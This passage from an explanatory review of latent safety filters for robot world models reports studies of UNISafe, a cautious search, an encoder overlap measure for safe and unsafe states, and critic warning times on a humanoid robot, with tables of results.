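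In a simulated task, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With a world model that had only its natural errors, the cautious search had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to that of the other filters. When the researchers made the model's predictions worse by changing its time step or delaying its camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. The cautious search had the highest success rate and failed much less often than ACoFi or the original filter.

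In the robot trials, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions and replayed each one with four filters, for 480 runs in total.

- *Familiar throws.* All four filters rescued a substantial number of the throws that would have failed.
- *Forceful throws*, in which the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. The original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. Both the cautious search and UNISafe prevented many, because UNISafe recognised the action as unfamiliar.
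- *Delayed images.* The world model received camera images from ten steps earlier, about two-thirds of a second. The best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the cautious search.

Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe did badly with delayed images because an old image still looks familiar but leads to a wrong prediction. The replays may also have made UNISafe look better than it is, since a recorded sequence continues whatever the filter does and so could not show the stalling seen in simulation. The trials suggest that the two signals suit different problems. Divergence can warn about an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it, while prediction error can reveal a change that the networks do not detect.

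Like a transition detector, this signal needs an observed result, so it can't provide a warning if the model's first bad prediction is about the action that breaks the vase. It also can't check a branch that the robot never takes, such as doing nothing in attainable utility preservation or continuing to run in the compensation for shutdown. A mechanism could use the prediction error from actions the robot did take to estimate the error for the others, but the model may not be equally accurate for them.

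### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent state

The filters described so far try to detect wrong predictions, but a problem can arise earlier, when the encoder compresses an image. The encoder is usually trained to help predict the next latent state, and it may discard details that matter for safety. If a scene with a vase in the arm's path and a scene without one produce the same latent state, any filter that uses only the latent state and the action must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them, however well its critic is trained.

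Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much this forces a filter to refuse safe actions. Two recorded images rarely produce exactly the same latent state, so they group similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. For example, suppose the data fill three cells:

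| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The overlap is (6 + 4)/20 = 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition must refuse all of B and C, which contain 10 of the 20 safe transitions, but it can accept all of A. By the same reasoning, the overlap always equals the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

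Their test used a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block is placed at random and appears only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared the latent states of an ordinary world model, a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels, and a separate encoder that learned only from the labels.

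They trained a classifier on each and set its threshold by conformal calibration, this time on 598 known hazards. The threshold was the 11th-lowest danger score among these hazards, so the classifier should miss a new hazard at most 2% of the time. Unlike UNISafe's guarantee, this one concerns missed dangers, but it covers only hazards of the same kind as the calibration examples.

| Latent state from | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
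|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the filter on the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, partly because they stopped the planner so often.

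All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as they were calibrated to do. But the filter built on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. This had little effect on its overall rate because hazards near walls were more common. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. This filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

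The overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The trained classifiers also refused far fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap, because they could make different decisions within a cell. The overlap is therefore better for comparing encoders than for predicting how a filter will behave. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended the guarantee from random actions to those a planner proposes.

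The warning signals in UNISafe and the cautious search may not detect this problem. If the encoder discards the block, the networks' predictions of the next latent state can match each other and the encoding of the next image until the ball hits the block.

### How early a safety value warns of failure

A correct warning helps only if it leaves time to act. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much warning time critics gave when predicting whether a humanoid robot would lose its balance or be hit by a ball. They trained the critics in simulation, then applied them to recordings from a real robot as it was pushed or had balls thrown at it. The critics did not control the robot.

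The study compares two training targets. With the usual one-step target from the safety Bellman equation, each update propagates information about a failure back only one step. The new target is computed over a random number of steps, averaging about 100 before a cap is applied, and uses the worst margin recorded over those steps. It includes the critic's value for the last state only some of the time, and less often when there are more steps.

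The first measure below is the warning time as a share of the time from the start of the episode to the failure. If a robot falls at step 100 and the critic first predicts this at step 20, the warning time is 80 steps, or 80%. The second measure is how often the critic rated a state as safe when that state led to a failure.

| Test | Warning time: one-step target | Warning time: longer target | Missed: one-step target | Missed: longer target |
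|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, balance | 22% | 99.98% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Real robot, balance | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

The longer target did much better, but results that were almost perfect in simulation were clearly imperfect on the robot. There, a shorter horizon of about two steps gave the best balance, providing 84% of the warning time and missing 19% of dangerous states. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls accurately.

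On the robot, the new method also used two critics and extra training terms, so the longer horizon accounts for only part of the improvement. A version with these changes that looked only one step ahead gave 74% of the full method's warning time for balance and 41% for thrown balls. The longer horizon therefore accounts for most of the improvement for thrown balls but less of it for balance.

The original latent filter and UNISafe both train their critics with one-step targets, so they could have the same weakness. The longer targets in this study came from complete simulator runs. A latent filter would have to compute them from longer imagined runs, where the world model's errors would have more steps to build up.
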